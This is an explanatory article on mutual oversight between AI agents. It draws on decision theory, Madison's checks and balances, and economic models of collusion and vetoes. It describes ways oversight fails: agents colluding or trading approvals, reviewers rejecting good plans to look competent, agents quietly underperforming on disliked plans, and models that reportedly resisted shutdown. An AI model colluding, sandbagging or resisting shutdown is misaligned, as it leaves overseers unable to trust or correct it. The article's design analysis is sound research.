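# Mutual Oversight Among AI Agents with Different Objectives or Risk Attitudes

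## What would it mean for two AI agents to check each other?

Mutual oversight among AI agents is an arrangement in which two or more AI systems can each examine the others' decisions and block or change them. A designer might deliberately make one agent give more weight to harm than its partner does, or make it more averse to risk, so that a risky plan needs the approval of an agent less inclined to accept it. Two-chamber legislatures use a similar idea, as do firms that separate requesting a payment from approving it.

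Using AI to supervise AI is already common, because it offers a speed and scale that human reviewers cannot match. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, warns that leading developers increasingly do this inside their own companies, including for safety evaluations, and that the people in charge may struggle to verify the oversight. *Governing AI Agents* (2025), a work of legal scholarship, calls the approach promising but "potentially perilous". It argues that monitoring agents are open to the same faults as the agents they watch, and that a failure could do wider damage because monitoring makes people trust agents more.

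### Agents, objectives and oversight

Here, an agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal. Today it is usually a language model with tools, such as a web browser or access to a payment system. Researchers have not agreed on a definition, and *The AI Agent Index* (2025), a catalogue of such systems, uses a loose list of properties instead. These include being able to accomplish a goal without precise instructions on how, and affecting the world with little human involvement.

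An agent's objective is the standard by which it ranks outcomes. Its reward weighting is how much weight that objective gives each kind of benefit and harm. Developers often state objectives that don't quite match what they want, a fault that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls goal misspecification. Adding a second agent with a different objective is a hedge against this, in the hope that the two objectives are wrong in different places.

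An agent is also distinct from its underlying model, the trained network it runs on, and two agents with different instructions can share one model. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability, describes a hypothetical case in which one copy of Anthropic's model Claude is told to book a traveller a flight to Istanbul and another is told to book the same traveller a flight to Copenhagen. It is hard to know whether the two copies are rivals, because each might be content as long as somebody books some flight. Their different instructions give them different tasks, but not necessarily different preferences.

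In most existing oversight between agents, a checker examines a worker that has no power over the checker. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) describes a system in which a stronger language model monitors a main agent and can send its answers back for revision. In an early version, the monitor was asked only to judge whether an answer was made up. Of its 118 vetoes, 46 were of wrong answers and 39 were of correct ones. The designers then put checks written in ordinary code before the monitor's judgement and let the main agent revise and resubmit once, but the agent still has no power over the monitor.

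Under mutual oversight, each agent can limit what the other does. *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (Mohsen and Naumov, 2026) comes closest to a formal definition. In its terms, an arrangement has "two-oversight" if, on every route to a harmful outcome, at least two agents each had, at some point, a strategy that would have avoided the harm whatever anyone else did. In the paper's example, six factories each discharge one load of pollutant, in a fixed order, into one of three lakes. Each factory can reach two of the lakes, and four loads in one lake kill its fish. One agent directs the first three factories and a second agent directs the last three. Because of where the factories stand, neither agent can put more than two loads into any lake, and either agent can choose to put exactly one load into each. An agent that does so keeps every lake to at most three loads, so if fish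 die, either agent could have prevented it alone.

Mohsen and Naumov also prove that whenever some division of control achieves two-oversight, some division between just two agents does too. The protection holds against one rogue agent but not against two working together. The definition concerns only power, so it doesn't require the agents to differ or give either one a motive to step in.

### One gamble, three reasons to refuse

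Suppose an agent can either do nothing or take a gamble with a 90% chance of gaining 100 and a 10% chance of losing 500. The usual way to value a gamble is to calculate its expected utility, which is the sum of each outcome's value times its probability. For an agent that counts gains and losses equally, the gamble is worth 90 − 50 = 40 and doing nothing is worth 0, so the agent accepts the gamble.

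Change the reward weighting, so that the agent counts each unit of loss three times. The sum becomes 90 − 150 = −60, and the agent refuses. It agrees with the first agent about the odds and about what would happen. It simply minds the damage more. (Any weight above 1.8 is enough to tip the decision.)

However, two agents with the same values and beliefs can still choose differently. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) describes two diners who both think a fashionable new restaurant is more than twice as good as a dull one, and who agree that they have a 50% chance of getting a table there. One tries for a table at the new restaurant, and the other books the dull one. They differ in risk attitude, which is how an agent ranks a gamble against a sure outcome when it knows the odds and the payoffs.

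A common way to model risk aversion is to give the agent a utility curve that flattens out, so that each extra unit of resources adds less utility than the one before. Suppose an agent holds 500 units and its utility is the square root of its holdings. It can take a gamble that leaves it with 600 units with probability 0.9 and nothing otherwise. The gamble's expected utility is 0.9 × √600 ≈ 22.0, which is less than the √500 ≈ 22.4 it gets from doing nothing, so the agent refuses. It values the gamble the same as a sure 486 units, 14 fewer than it already has.

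This sort of caution depends on how much the agent already has, so a designer who gives an agent a square-root utility function does not fix how cautious it will be. If the same agent starts with 1,000, the gamble has an expected utility of about 32.1, compared with 31.6 for declining, and the agent accepts.

Clatterbuck and colleagues prefer to keep risk attitude separate from utility. One such theory, from the philosopher Lara Buchak, starts from the worst outcome and shrinks the probability of doing better. In the gamble above, the agent is sure of at least −500 and has a 0.9 chance of 600 more. Squaring the 0.9, as Buchak does in her working example, gives −500 + 0.81 × 600 = −14, so the agent again refuses, even though its utility is linear. (The 14 matches the earlier figure because the loss wipes out the square-root agent's entire 500.) One reason for the separation is that no single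 utility curve for money fits a pair of choices that the economist Maurice Allais described in 1953. Most people refuse to trade an 11% chance of $1 million for a 10% chance of $5 million when refusing guarantees them the million, but they accept the same trade when they will probably end up with nothing either way.

The remaining reason an agent might refuse is that it believes a loss is too likely. An agent that weighs gains and losses equally and is not risk-averse, but thinks the chance of loss is 20%, expects a net result of 80 − 100 = −20. Such an agent would expect to break even if it thought the chance of loss was one in six.

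The three refusals look identical from outside, so a designer needs to see other choices to tell them apart. For example, the designer could offer each agent an action that is certain to bring 100 units of benefit and 50 of harm. An agent that gives harm three times the weight of benefit would refuse this too, while the other two would accept it.

| Agent | The gamble, on its own estimate of the odds | A sure 100 of benefit with 50 of harm | The gamble, once it accepts that the chance of loss is 10% |
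|---|---|---|---|
| Counts gains and losses equally | Accepts (40) | Accepts (50) | Accepts (40) |
| Counts losses three times | Refuses (−60) | Refuses (−50) | Refuses (−60) |
| Square-root utility, holds 500 | Refuses (22.0 against 22.4) | Accepts (23.5 against 22.4) | Refuses (22.0 against 22.4) |
| Puts the chance of loss at 20% | Refuses (−20) | Accepts (50) | Accepts (40) |

Some attitudes don't fit neatly into the table's categories. Psychologists have found that people often weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain, and some of the literature treats this as a risk attitude. Another example is ambiguity aversion, a dislike of gambles with unknown odds, which disappears once the odds are known.

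The last column shows why the source of a disagreement matters. Evidence about the odds can settle a difference of belief, but neither of the others. Suppose the agents obtain a record of 1,000 similar gambles. A 10% loss rate would produce about 100 losses and a 20% rate about 200, and chance would typically move either figure by only a dozen or so. One of the two agents would then have to revise its estimate. If that is the pessimist, it rightly stops being a check on this gamble. The agent that gives losses triple weight can accept the whole record and still refuse the gamble without making a mistake.

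When a harm is rare, data may not settle even a disagreement about beliefs. If one agent puts the chance of disaster at one in 10,000 and the other at one in 5,000, a record of 1,000 cases will most likely contain no disasters under either estimate.

### From two judgements to one action

When evidence does not resolve the agents' disagreement, they need a decision rule to turn their two judgements into one action. Under the veto rule, the pair acts only if both agents approve. Under the either-may-act rule, one agent's approval is enough. Under the averaging rule, the pair takes the midpoint of the two agents' choices.

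Two agents can average their choices only if the options come in degrees. If one agent would accept the gamble and the other would decline it, there is a midpoint only if the pair can take half the gamble, to gain 50 or lose 250. Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, used averaging with agents that all ran on the same model but were given personas, short texts that told each one how to feel about risk. Each agent picked one of nine positions between safe and risky, and the pair adopted the midpoint.

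### What a second agent might add

A second agent can improve a decision even when it has the same preferences as the first, so when a check succeeds, it is hard to tell why. Suppose two agents both weight losses three times as heavily as gains, so both should refuse the gamble. The first misreads the possible loss as 50, calculates 90 − 15 = 75 and accepts. The second reads the figure correctly and objects. The check works here because the second agent didn't make the first one's mistake.

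The second agent may also disagree because it has different information. For example, it may have seen a maintenance log showing a 20% chance of loss. Its partner would refuse too if it had the log, so the simplest remedy is to share it. The disagreement comes from different preferences only if it remains when both agents have the same facts and reason without error. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) surveys what can go wrong among groups of agents and draws similar distinctions. It treats unequal information, and failures that agents share because they are alike, as problems largely independent of the agents' objectives. An experiment in which two agents beat one is therefore weak evidence for the value of differing preferences until someone has ruled out extra information and the correction of errors as explanations.

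### Three conditions

Two agents with different objectives or risk attitudes can restrain each other's risky decisions only if the difference consistently affects what they decide. The cautious agent must keep refusing the same kind of gamble when the wording or stakes change and when its partner argues back. Instructing an agent to be careful might produce this consistency, or it might produce an agent that talks about danger and then approves the gamble.

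Each agent also needs both the power and a reason to object. The right amount of power is hard to set, as Ali (2026) found in *Who May Overrule the Agent?*, a study of one-way review. A language model reviewed proposals for policy decisions, and Ali applied the same reviews under two rules. When the reviewer's recommendation was final, it replaced 85 of 96 correct proposals with worse ones, and this happened with both models tested. When the reviewer could replace a proposal only by showing that it broke a protected limit and that the replacement did not, no correct proposal changed, and the reviewer repaired violations just as often. On a second set of tasks, however, this narrower power lost most of the improvements that final authority had allowed to proposals that were permissible but not the best available. Both models were small by current standards, so the rates may not carry over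 to stronger ones.

An agent with the power to check another agent also needs a reason to use it. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) cites a warning from an industry analysis that agents, unlike people, can approve their own requests "by routing through each other". Hammond and colleagues call this kind of unwanted cooperation collusion. Designers want agents to agree in most joint work, but in mutual oversight, agreeing too easily can be a failure.

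Finally, the two agents must not tend to make the same mistakes. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists shared blind spots among the hazards of running several agents on the same model. Two checkers that miss the same cases more often than chance would predict give less protection than two independent ones. If both agents misread the loss of 500 as 50, even the one that gives losses triple weight sees a comfortable gain, and both approve the gamble.

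## Which human institutions is the idea borrowed from, and how well do they work?

In *Federalist 51* (1788), James Madison argued that the branches of government under the new United States Constitution would restrain one another if the people who run each branch had the "necessary constitutional means, and personal motives" to resist the others. For example, a president needs the power to veto a bill and must also want to use it.

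Madison expected officials' motives for checking each other to come from their positions rather than their characters. He wanted the pay of the executive and the judges to be independent of the legislature, because otherwise their independence in everything else would be "merely nominal". His essay also ties each official's interests to the rights of the office, so a president who defends the presidency is also protecting a personal interest. Two officials can therefore restrain each other even if they are equally greedy and neither is wiser or more cautious, provided that each loses when the other gains.

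Madison's president would want to keep his powers for their own sake. Giving two AI agents different reward weightings creates a different kind of motive. An agent that gives losses triple weight has a reason to refuse a bad gamble, because it dislikes the likely result, but it has a reason to protect its veto only if it foresees needing it later. Suppose its partner suggests that they stop reviewing each other's work to save time. The cautious agent may agree if it sees no danger in today's tasks and doesn't think about tomorrow's.

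### A budget that needs two signatures

Persson, Roland and Tabellini, in *Separation of Powers and Political Accountability* (1997), turned the constitutional argument into an economic model. They treat elections as the main way to discipline politicians, but not as enough on their own. They argue that checks and balances help by giving the executive and the legislature conflicting interests while requiring both to agree on policy.

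A simplified example with invented numbers shows why both parts matter. Suppose a government can raise up to 100 more in tax than public services cost, and whoever controls the money can pocket the excess. Voters find out only afterwards, when they can vote out the people responsible. Another term in office is worth 60 in total.

If voters insist on complete honesty, a single ruler does better by taking the 100 and giving up the next term, which is worth 60. Voters can prevent this by overlooking theft of up to 40, since 40 now plus the next term equals 100.

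Dividing the government into two bodies makes the theft worse if each can tax and spend without the other's consent. Another term is now worth 30 to each body, and voters overlook theft of up to *r* by each. A body that stays within the limit gets *r* + 30. A body that breaks it can take everything the other leaves, which is 100 − *r*. Voters therefore have to set *r* at 35 or more to make the limit worth keeping, so they lose at least 70 in total. An earlier version of the paper, *Separation of Powers and Accountability* (1996), calls this a "common pool" problem.

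Requiring both bodies to agree stops them racing to grab what is left, but it does not create a conflict of interest. If the two bodies agree to take everything and share it equally, each gets 50 and gives up a term worth 30. To prevent that, voters must let each body take 20, or 40 in total, which leaves voters no better off than under the single ruler.

In the arrangement that Persson and colleagues study, the president sets the tax rate and the legislature decides how to spend the money. If the legislature alone can pocket the excess, the president gains nothing from raising taxes too high and could lose a term worth 30 by doing so. She therefore keeps taxes down, and voters don't have to overlook any theft.

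| Who can take the excess tax | Theft that voters must overlook |
|---|---|
| A single ruler | 40 |
| Two bodies, each able to tax and spend alone | 70 |
| Two bodies that must agree and share the excess equally | 40 |
| Two bodies that must agree, with only the legislature able to gain | 0 |

The comparison suggests that under the either-may-act rule, a second AI agent adds another source of danger. Each agent can cause harm without the other's consent, as can the bodies that tax and spend separately. The veto rule removes that problem, but it adds little protection against a plan that both agents would approve.

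### When the checker can be bought

The last arrangement in the table works only if the president and the legislature cannot make a private deal. The legislature could offer her 40 of the 100, which is 10 more than another term is worth to her, and keep 60, twice what another term is worth to the legislature. To make such a deal unattractive, voters would again have to overlook 40.

The legislature gives up a term worth 30, so it cannot profitably offer more than 70. A president whose next term was worth more than 70 would refuse every such offer. This gives voters a reason to make the presidency valuable, besides attracting good candidates.

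It also shows that checks that reduce what officials can take may make them cheaper for a rich outsider to influence. The ruler who keeps 40 and expects another term worth 60 would want at least 100 from a lobbyist before risking both. The president who steals nothing would accept a little over 30. This effect is one possible explanation for why voters in several Latin American countries have willingly removed checks on their presidents.

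Firms face a similar problem when an owner pays a supervisor to report on a worker. Suppose the worker would gain £50 by hiding a fault. The worker can offer the supervisor up to £50 for silence, so the owner must offer more than £50 for reporting the fault. If the owner makes bribes harder to deliver secretly, a smaller reward is enough. For example, if the supervisor gets only 60 pence of benefit from every pound the worker spends on the bribe, the reward need only be just over £30.

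AI agents have no obvious use for a bribe, but agents that repeatedly review each other could repay one approval with another. Human conspirators have trouble trusting each other because they can't enforce a secret agreement in court, but software might get around this. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, discuss agents that can read each other's source code and make their behaviour depend on it. In theory, such agents can cooperate even in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player would ordinarily do better by betraying the other. Reading each other's code could therefore make corrupt promises credible as well as honest ones.

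Agents may be able to collude without promising each other anything. Hadfield and Koh describe experiments in which independent pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level. One proposed explanation is that the algorithms did not try price cuts often enough to learn that these could be profitable. If so, forcing them to explore more pushes prices back towards the competitive level. A designer who looks only for messages arranging a deal would miss this kind of collusion.

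### Objecting in order to look competent

Madison's remedy makes officials want to defend their own position, but this can also make them obstruct good decisions. *A Political Economy of the Separation of Electoral Origin* (Buisseret, 2013) studies a proposer who submits a policy and a reviewer who can pass or veto it. Each may have high or low ability. Voters learn whether the policy works only if the reviewer passes it.

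In Buisseret's basic model, an able proposer always submits a good policy, while a weak one does so half the time. An able reviewer can tell good policies from bad, but a weak reviewer's information is no better than a coin toss. Voters gain 1 from a good policy, lose 1 from a bad one and get 0 from a veto. If each politician has an even chance of being able, three policies in four are good, and a weak reviewer serves voters best by passing everything, which gives them 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 on average.

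However, if weak reviewers did this, only able reviewers would ever veto anything, so a veto would look like proof of ability. A weak reviewer who passes a policy has a one-in-four chance of being exposed when it fails, and its success would not set her apart from an able reviewer. If voters elect her separately from the proposer, she is better off vetoing some policies that she has no reason to think are bad. Buisseret calls this "specious rejection".

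Now suppose voters must keep or dismiss the two politicians together. A veto from an able reviewer shows that the policy was bad, so the proposer must be weak. Keeping this pair would be worth 0.5 to voters in the next round, because half of the proposals would be good and the reviewer would stop the rest. A new pair would be worth 0.625 on average. Voters therefore dismiss both, and a weak reviewer can no longer save her job by vetoing a policy just to look able.

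This runs against the usual advice to keep a checker's career separate from that of the person being checked. Buisseret finds that separate elections would always be better if voters could see politicians' abilities directly, but can be worse when voters have to judge ability from the politicians' decisions. He also cites a model by Fox and Van Weelden in which voters may do better with a reviewer who cares about the proposer's reputation than with one who cares only about her own.

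Designers of AI agents could easily repeat this mistake. If a developer scores a reviewing agent by how many proposals it rejects, the agent can raise its score by rejecting good ones. Checking a sample of rejected proposals would help, for example by trying them in a simulation. The developer would learn whether a vetoed plan would have worked, which Buisseret's voters cannot.

Deadlock also makes it hard to assign blame. *Energy versus Safety* compares presidents who can act alone with presidents who need the legislature's agreement. In its model, voters replace both politicians after a deadlock, even though at least one of them must have shared the voters' aims. Letting the president act alone can sometimes benefit voters, partly because it shows them more about what the president wants. An operator who sees only that two AI agents failed to agree has a similar problem, although a record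 of each agent's reasons would make it easier to tell which one was at fault.

Stephenson and Nzelibe (2010), in *Political Accountability Under Alternative Institutional Regimes*, find that adding a veto player need not affect how likely a policy change is. They compare a president who decides alone, one who needs the consent of Congress, and one who may either seek consent or act alone. Voters who worry about a biased president punish failures more than they reward successes, but they do this less when there are internal checks, which can leave the president freer to propose risky policies. The same could happen if people who run AI agents relaxed other safeguards after adding a reviewer. The reviewer might stop some bad plans while the looser safeguards let more of them reach review.

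### Paid opponents and reluctant helpers

Courts have a different person argue each side. The economic case for doing this inside a firm is that it is hard to pay one person in a way that makes them look for evidence on both sides, and this holds even if the two people have the same values.

Suppose a firm is deciding whether to expand a factory, close it or leave it alone. An investigator can search for evidence for expansion and, separately, for evidence for closure. Each search has a 50% chance of finding something. If the investigator finds evidence on one side only, the firm acts on it. If the investigator finds evidence on both sides, or on neither, the firm leaves the factory alone. The firm cannot observe how hard the investigator searched, so it can base the investigator's pay only on its final decision.

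A bonus for leaving the factory alone would reward the investigator for doing nothing. A bonus for changing something works little better. One search gives a 50% chance of a bonus, and committing to both searches still gives a 50% chance of finding evidence on exactly one side, so the second search takes effort without making the bonus more likely. An investigator who searches one side at a time has even more reason to stop after finding something, because evidence on the other side would cancel the bonus.

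Two investigators solve this problem if the firm pays one when it expands the factory and the other when it closes the factory. Each earns the bonus when they find evidence and the other does not, which happens a quarter of the time. A bonus of four times the cost of a search is just enough to make each of them search, and the firm ends up with evidence on both sides. But each has a reason to hide anything that helps the other.

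Having two sides argue opposite cases is one of the easier human arrangements to copy, because a developer can reward two agents for doing it without having to find people who believe each case. This gives the developer a wider search for evidence, but it does not mean that either agent would refuse a dangerous action once the argument was over.

Disagreement can also influence a decision without a veto if the decision-maker depends on someone else to carry it out. Suppose a manager must choose between projects A and B. With full effort, the better project has an 80% chance of success and the worse one has 40%. The manager knows which is better but is biased toward A, because success on A is worth 25 to her and success on B only 10. Her assistant gives full effort to the project he prefers and three-quarters effort to the other, which reduces its chance of success by a quarter.

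When B is the better project, the manager still chooses A if her assistant also prefers A, because she expects 0.4 × 25 = 10 from A and 0.6 × 10 = 6 from B. If the assistant prefers B, she expects 0.3 × 25 = 7.5 from A and 0.8 × 10 = 8 from B, so she chooses B. When A is better, she chooses A with either assistant. If each project is equally likely to be the better one, appointing the assistant who disagrees with her raises the average chance of success from 60% to 70%.

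The benefit disappears if he dislikes project A too much. If he gives it only half his effort, the average chance of success falls back to 60%, and if he gives it a quarter, the average falls to 50%. The manager still chooses correctly in both cases, but she can't get project A done properly.

Developers would usually treat this behaviour as a fault in an AI agent. An agent that quietly puts less effort into plans it dislikes is hard to supervise, because poor results could come from reluctance, lack of ability or a bad plan. An open refusal would influence the decision in a similar way and be much easier to notice.

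### Why success in firms is hard to measure

Economic models can show how a check might work, but not how often it does. Evidence from firms with strong internal checks, such as banks whose risk managers can overrule traders, is hard to interpret because banks that are already cautious may be more likely to appoint such managers.

Imagine 100 banks with cautious owners and 100 with bold ones. In a crisis, 5% of the cautious banks and 15% of the bold ones fail, whether or not they have an independent risk manager. Eighty of the cautious banks have one, but only 20 of the bold banks do. We would expect seven failures among the 100 banks with risk managers and 13 among the 100 without. The managers would appear to cut failures almost in half despite having no effect.

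Following the same bank over time is better than comparing different banks, because it removes the effect of fixed differences between them. However, a new chief executive might strengthen the risk department and sell the riskiest assets in the same month. A rule that forced some banks to appoint an independent risk manager and left similar banks alone would provide more convincing evidence.

Laboratory experiments avoid this problem by deciding at random who works alone and who works in a pair. Random assignment is especially useful for testing the "four-eyes principle", under which two people must approve a decision. The principle should reduce corruption if the two people decide independently. For example, if 30% of officials would accept a bribe, both officials would accept in only 9% of pairs.

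But officials who share a decision usually talk to each other. In this example, 42% of pairs contain one official who would accept the bribe and one who would refuse. If the corrupt official persuades the honest one half the time, another 21% of pairs accept, which brings the total to 30%, the same as with one signature. If persuasion succeeds more than half the time, requiring two signatures increases corruption, whatever proportion of officials would accept a bribe alone.

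So it matters whether the two people commit to their judgements before they talk. A designer can easily take the same precaution with AI agents by recording each agent's verdict before showing it the other's. This prevents either verdict from influencing the other, but it doesn't correct blind spots the agents share.

### Three branches and an organisation chart

Some AI designs explicitly copy political institutions. In *A Checks-and-Balances Framework for Context-Aware Ethical AI Alignment*, Chang separates an AI system into knowledge, legislative and judicial domains. He presents this as an alternative to relying on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. In his view, that method leaves developers fixing problems one by one as they appear.

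Two components, Dike and Eris, do most of the checking. Dike makes an initial decision about whether a text meets ethical guidelines, and Eris challenges that decision and looks for cultural context that Dike has missed. In one of Chang's examples, Dike flags as inappropriate a sentence that describes kissing on both cheeks as a normal way for men to greet friends. Eris supplies the context that the user is in France, where this greeting is ordinary, and the system approves the sentence with a note about the custom.

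Eris improved this decision by supplying a fact that Dike had overlooked. That is useful, but Madison wanted officials with competing interests to check each other, and the improvement here did not come from a difference in preferences.

The debate between the two components is also quite unlike politics. Chang gives it a "contentiousness" level that starts at 90%. In each round, Dike argues for its decision, Eris argues against it, and the system assesses how strong their arguments are. The system then multiplies the contentiousness by 0.8 and starts another round. The debate ends after ten rounds, when the level drops below 10%, or sooner if it reaches a maximum number of rounds.

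The level therefore falls on a fixed schedule, whether or not anyone has answered Eris's objections. Unlike Eris's, a senator's opposition to a bill does not automatically fall by a fifth after every speech. The schedule may be a sensible way to end a discussion, but a designer who wanted Eris to hold out against a dangerous decision would need to add something, such as a veto that lasts until Dike meets a stated condition.

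Chang tested the framework on 9,700 love letters, chosen for their wide range of emotional intensity and their cultural variation. He reports that the adversarial review made ethical judgements less subjective and sent 5% of cases to a human. The 5% figure does not measure how many of the other decisions were right. Reviewing love letters is also very different from reviewing decisions about payments or dangerous equipment, where the reviewer has to stop an action before it does damage.

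Firms are a broader source of ideas. Xian, Gabison and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles*, argue that designers should learn from research on how organisations divide work and manage their members. They don't recommend copying human organisations directly, because language-model agents have no bodies or human life history and can be inconsistent in their assigned roles over a long exchange.

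Their comparison of firms and agent systems shows where the analogy is weakest. In a firm, managers set the goals, while contracts and the balance of risk and reward shape employees' incentives. In an agent system, the user or provider sets the goals, and a reward function supplies the incentives. Directors or trustees oversee a firm, while the company that builds an agent platform decides how to oversee the agents, subject to regulation. If that company builds both a worker and its reviewer, they are separate only because the company keeps them so.

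Xian and colleagues also propose a test for whether a borrowed principle is useful. A principle *H* helps an agent system *S* if its average performance *R*, over a chosen set of tasks *T*, is higher than under some baseline principle *H*₀:

𝔼ₜ[*R*(*S*; *H*)] > 𝔼ₜ[*R*(*S*; *H*₀)]

The result depends heavily on the choice of *R*, so two developers who agree on all the facts about a reviewer could still disagree about whether to keep it. Suppose a system considers 90 good plans and 10 harmful ones, and carries them all out. Adding a reviewer stops eight of the harmful plans but also ten good ones. If *R* counts only the good plans completed, performance falls from 90 to 80 and the reviewer seems not worth having. If *R* also subtracts five for each harmful plan carried out, performance rises from 40 to 70.

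### What people bring to the job

Institutions in which people check one another rely on conditions that their designers rarely have to create. The people usually have separate careers, can be held personally liable, and have reputations to lose. They often know different things, and they were brought up differently. AI agents lack some of these conditions by default, and creating the missing ones can cause new problems.

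**Separate careers.** A senator can keep her seat when the president loses his, and an auditor can find another job after falling out with a client. An AI agent has no such career. A developer could keep or replace each agent according to its own record, but this would motivate the agent only if its objective gave some weight to staying in use. Deliberately adding that motive would be risky. Hadfield and Koh cite experiments in which some models already resisted shutdown. Madison wanted officials to be attached to their offices, but a developer must be able to remove an agent that is working badly.

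An accountant who signs false accounts is personally liable and may lose money or go to prison. An AI agent has no property or liberty to lose, so punishment has to fall on the people and companies responsible for it. Xian and colleagues note that the provider's design decisions determine who is legally liable when an agent system fails. If one company supplies both the worker agent and the reviewer agent, that company pays whichever agent was at fault. Buying the agents from two companies, and making each liable for its own agent's mistakes, would restore some of the separation between a firm and its auditor.

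**Reputation.** People guard their reputations because future employers and voters will remember what they did. An AI agent may keep no memory of its past reviews, but its operator can keep a record for it. This record could be better than a human one in one respect, because the operator can give the same agent thousands of test cases before trusting it with a real decision. The record is useful only if the agent keeps behaving the same way. Hadfield and Koh point to doubts about whether language models have stable preferences, and a developer may replace the underlying model while keeping the agent's name, in which case a good record could belong to a model no longer in use.

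**Private information.** A reviewer who has her own sources can notice things that the proposer missed or hid. A designer can give AI agents this advantage by letting them see different records, or by making the reviewer gather its own evidence before it sees the proposal. A reviewer that sees only the proposer's summary is unlikely to find a fact the proposer left out. But agents with separate access may also object to things that the other agent could easily have explained.

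Two people who work in the same office will normally have had different parents, teachers and jobs, whereas two agents that share an underlying model have had the same training, even if their instructions differ. Xian and colleagues describe systems whose agents come from different providers, which may give them complementary skills and different safety standards. Using several providers is probably the closest equivalent to hiring people from different backgrounds, though providers can train their models on much of the same material.

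Hadfield and Koh note that a designer can, in principle, choose an AI agent's preferences quite flexibly, whereas constitution-writers such as Madison had to work with the ambitions that people already had. The designer could make one agent care more about harm from the start, instead of relying on rivalry between offices. However, they also compare a reward function to an incomplete contract, because in practice the developer cannot specify what the agent should do in every situation and cannot be sure what the trained agent is actually trying to achieve.

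The freedom to choose agents' preferences can also cause trouble when the two agents work for different people. Hadfield and Koh consider agents that bargain for their owners. An owner often gains by sending an agent that is less eager to reach a deal, so each owner has a reason to choose a more stubborn agent than the other's. They warn that this could become a race to the bottom that destroys the gains from bargaining. If two companies each supplied one agent in a mutual-oversight pair, they could face the same temptation. Each might make its agent harder to satisfy until the pair rejected plans that both companies would have approved.

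## When can differing preferences stop a risky decision?

Suppose two agents agree on every fact and probability and differ only in how heavily they count losses. The bold agent gives each unit of loss a weight of 1, and the cautious agent gives it a weight of 3. They consider gambles that have a 90% chance of gaining 100 and a 10% chance of losing some larger amount.

An agent approves a gamble if *B* − *wL* is positive, where *B* is the expected benefit, *L* is the expected loss, and *w* is the weight the agent gives to losses. The bold agent (*w* = 1) therefore approves whenever *B* is greater than *L*, and the cautious agent (*w* = 3) approves only when *B* is more than three times *L*.

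The bold agent accepts every gamble that the cautious agent accepts. Under the veto rule, the pair therefore acts as the cautious agent would alone, and under the either-may-act rule it acts as the bold agent would. If the pair averages the two weights, it behaves like a single agent with a weight of 2.

| Loss if the gamble fails | Bold agent's score | Cautious agent's score | Veto rule | Either-may-act rule | Score with the average weight |
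|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 65 | 15 | Accept | Accept | 40 |
| 400 | 50 | −30 | Refuse | Accept | 10 |
| 500 | 40 | −60 | Refuse | Accept | −10 |
| 1,000 | −10 | −210 | Refuse | Refuse | −110 |

Averaging the agents' choices can allow more risk than averaging their weights. Suppose the agents are setting the speed of a production line, where a speed of *x* brings a benefit of 12*x* and expected damage of *x*². An agent that gives damage a weight of *w* prefers a speed of 6/*w*, so the bold agent (*w* = 1) prefers 6 and the cautious agent (*w* = 3) prefers 2. The average of their choices is 4, but an agent with their average weight of 2 would choose 3.

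A veto is also less restrictive in this case if the bold agent makes the proposals. If the only alternative is leaving the line switched off, the cautious agent will accept any speed below 4, because 12*x* − 3*x*² is positive up to that point. The bold agent can therefore get approval for a speed just under 4. To get the cautious agent's preferred speed, the designer has to let the cautious agent choose it.

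More vetoes do not necessarily mean more restraint either. Tsebelis (2000), in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, considers parties arranged along a line of opinion. If the parties at both ends have a veto, giving one to a party between them has no effect, because any change that suits both ends also suits the middle. Tsebelis calls the middle party "absorbed". Similarly, adding a third agent with a weight of 2 to the bold and cautious agents would not change any decision under the veto rule.

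So a designer who wants the cautious agent's decisions can use that agent alone. A pair refuses more than either member would by itself only if each agent refuses something the other would accept.

Two agents that are cautious in different ways can each refuse an action that the other accepts. The agent that triples losses refuses an action that is certain to bring 100 of benefit and 50 of harm. An agent that follows Buchak's rule, and squares the probability of doing better than the worst outcome, accepts it because the net gain of 50 is certain. If both agents are instead offered a 20% chance of gaining 100 and an 80% chance of losing 5, the first calculates a score of 20 − 12 = 8 and accepts, while the second calculates −5 + 0.04 × 105 = −0.8 and refuses. Under the veto rule, the pair turns down both offers.

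### Agents that worry about different things

A more practical way to get this effect is to have the agents weight harms differently. Suppose a retailer uses two agents to review business proposals. Agent A weights privacy losses at 1 and financial losses at 3, while agent B reverses these weights.

| Proposal | Benefit | Privacy loss | Financial loss | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
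| Sell customers' purchase histories | 11 | 4 | 1 | 11 − 4 − 3 = 4 | 11 − 12 − 1 = −2 |
| Offer credit to risky customers | 11 | 1 | 4 | 11 − 1 − 12 = −2 | 11 − 3 − 4 = 4 |
| Do both | 22 | 5 | 5 | 22 − 5 − 15 = 2 | 22 − 15 − 5 = 2 |

B vetoes the sale of purchase histories and A vetoes the credit scheme. Either agent working alone would have let one of them through.

The pair also blocks fewer proposals than a single agent that gives heavy weight to both kinds of loss. A proposal with a benefit of 11 and a loss of 2 of each kind scores 3 with both agents, so it passes. An agent that tripled both kinds of loss would score it −1 and refuse.

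One agent could make the same decisions by calculating both scores and refusing if either was negative. The advantage of using two agents is that if one agent's objective were faulty, the other's test would still apply. This advantage depends on the agents failing separately as well as having different preferences.

### Trading one approval for another

In the last row of the table, each agent gets 2 if the agents approve both proposals and nothing if they reject both, so they have a reason to make a deal. As in Persson and colleagues' budget model, a private bargain can undo a check that depends on conflicting interests.

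Whether this is bad depends on why the designer wanted the vetoes. If the designer would accept any plan that both agents score above zero, the bargain is an improvement. But if the designer included B to stop any project that reduces customers' privacy by 4 units, the project has gone ahead anyway, though neither agent has made a mistake by its own standards.

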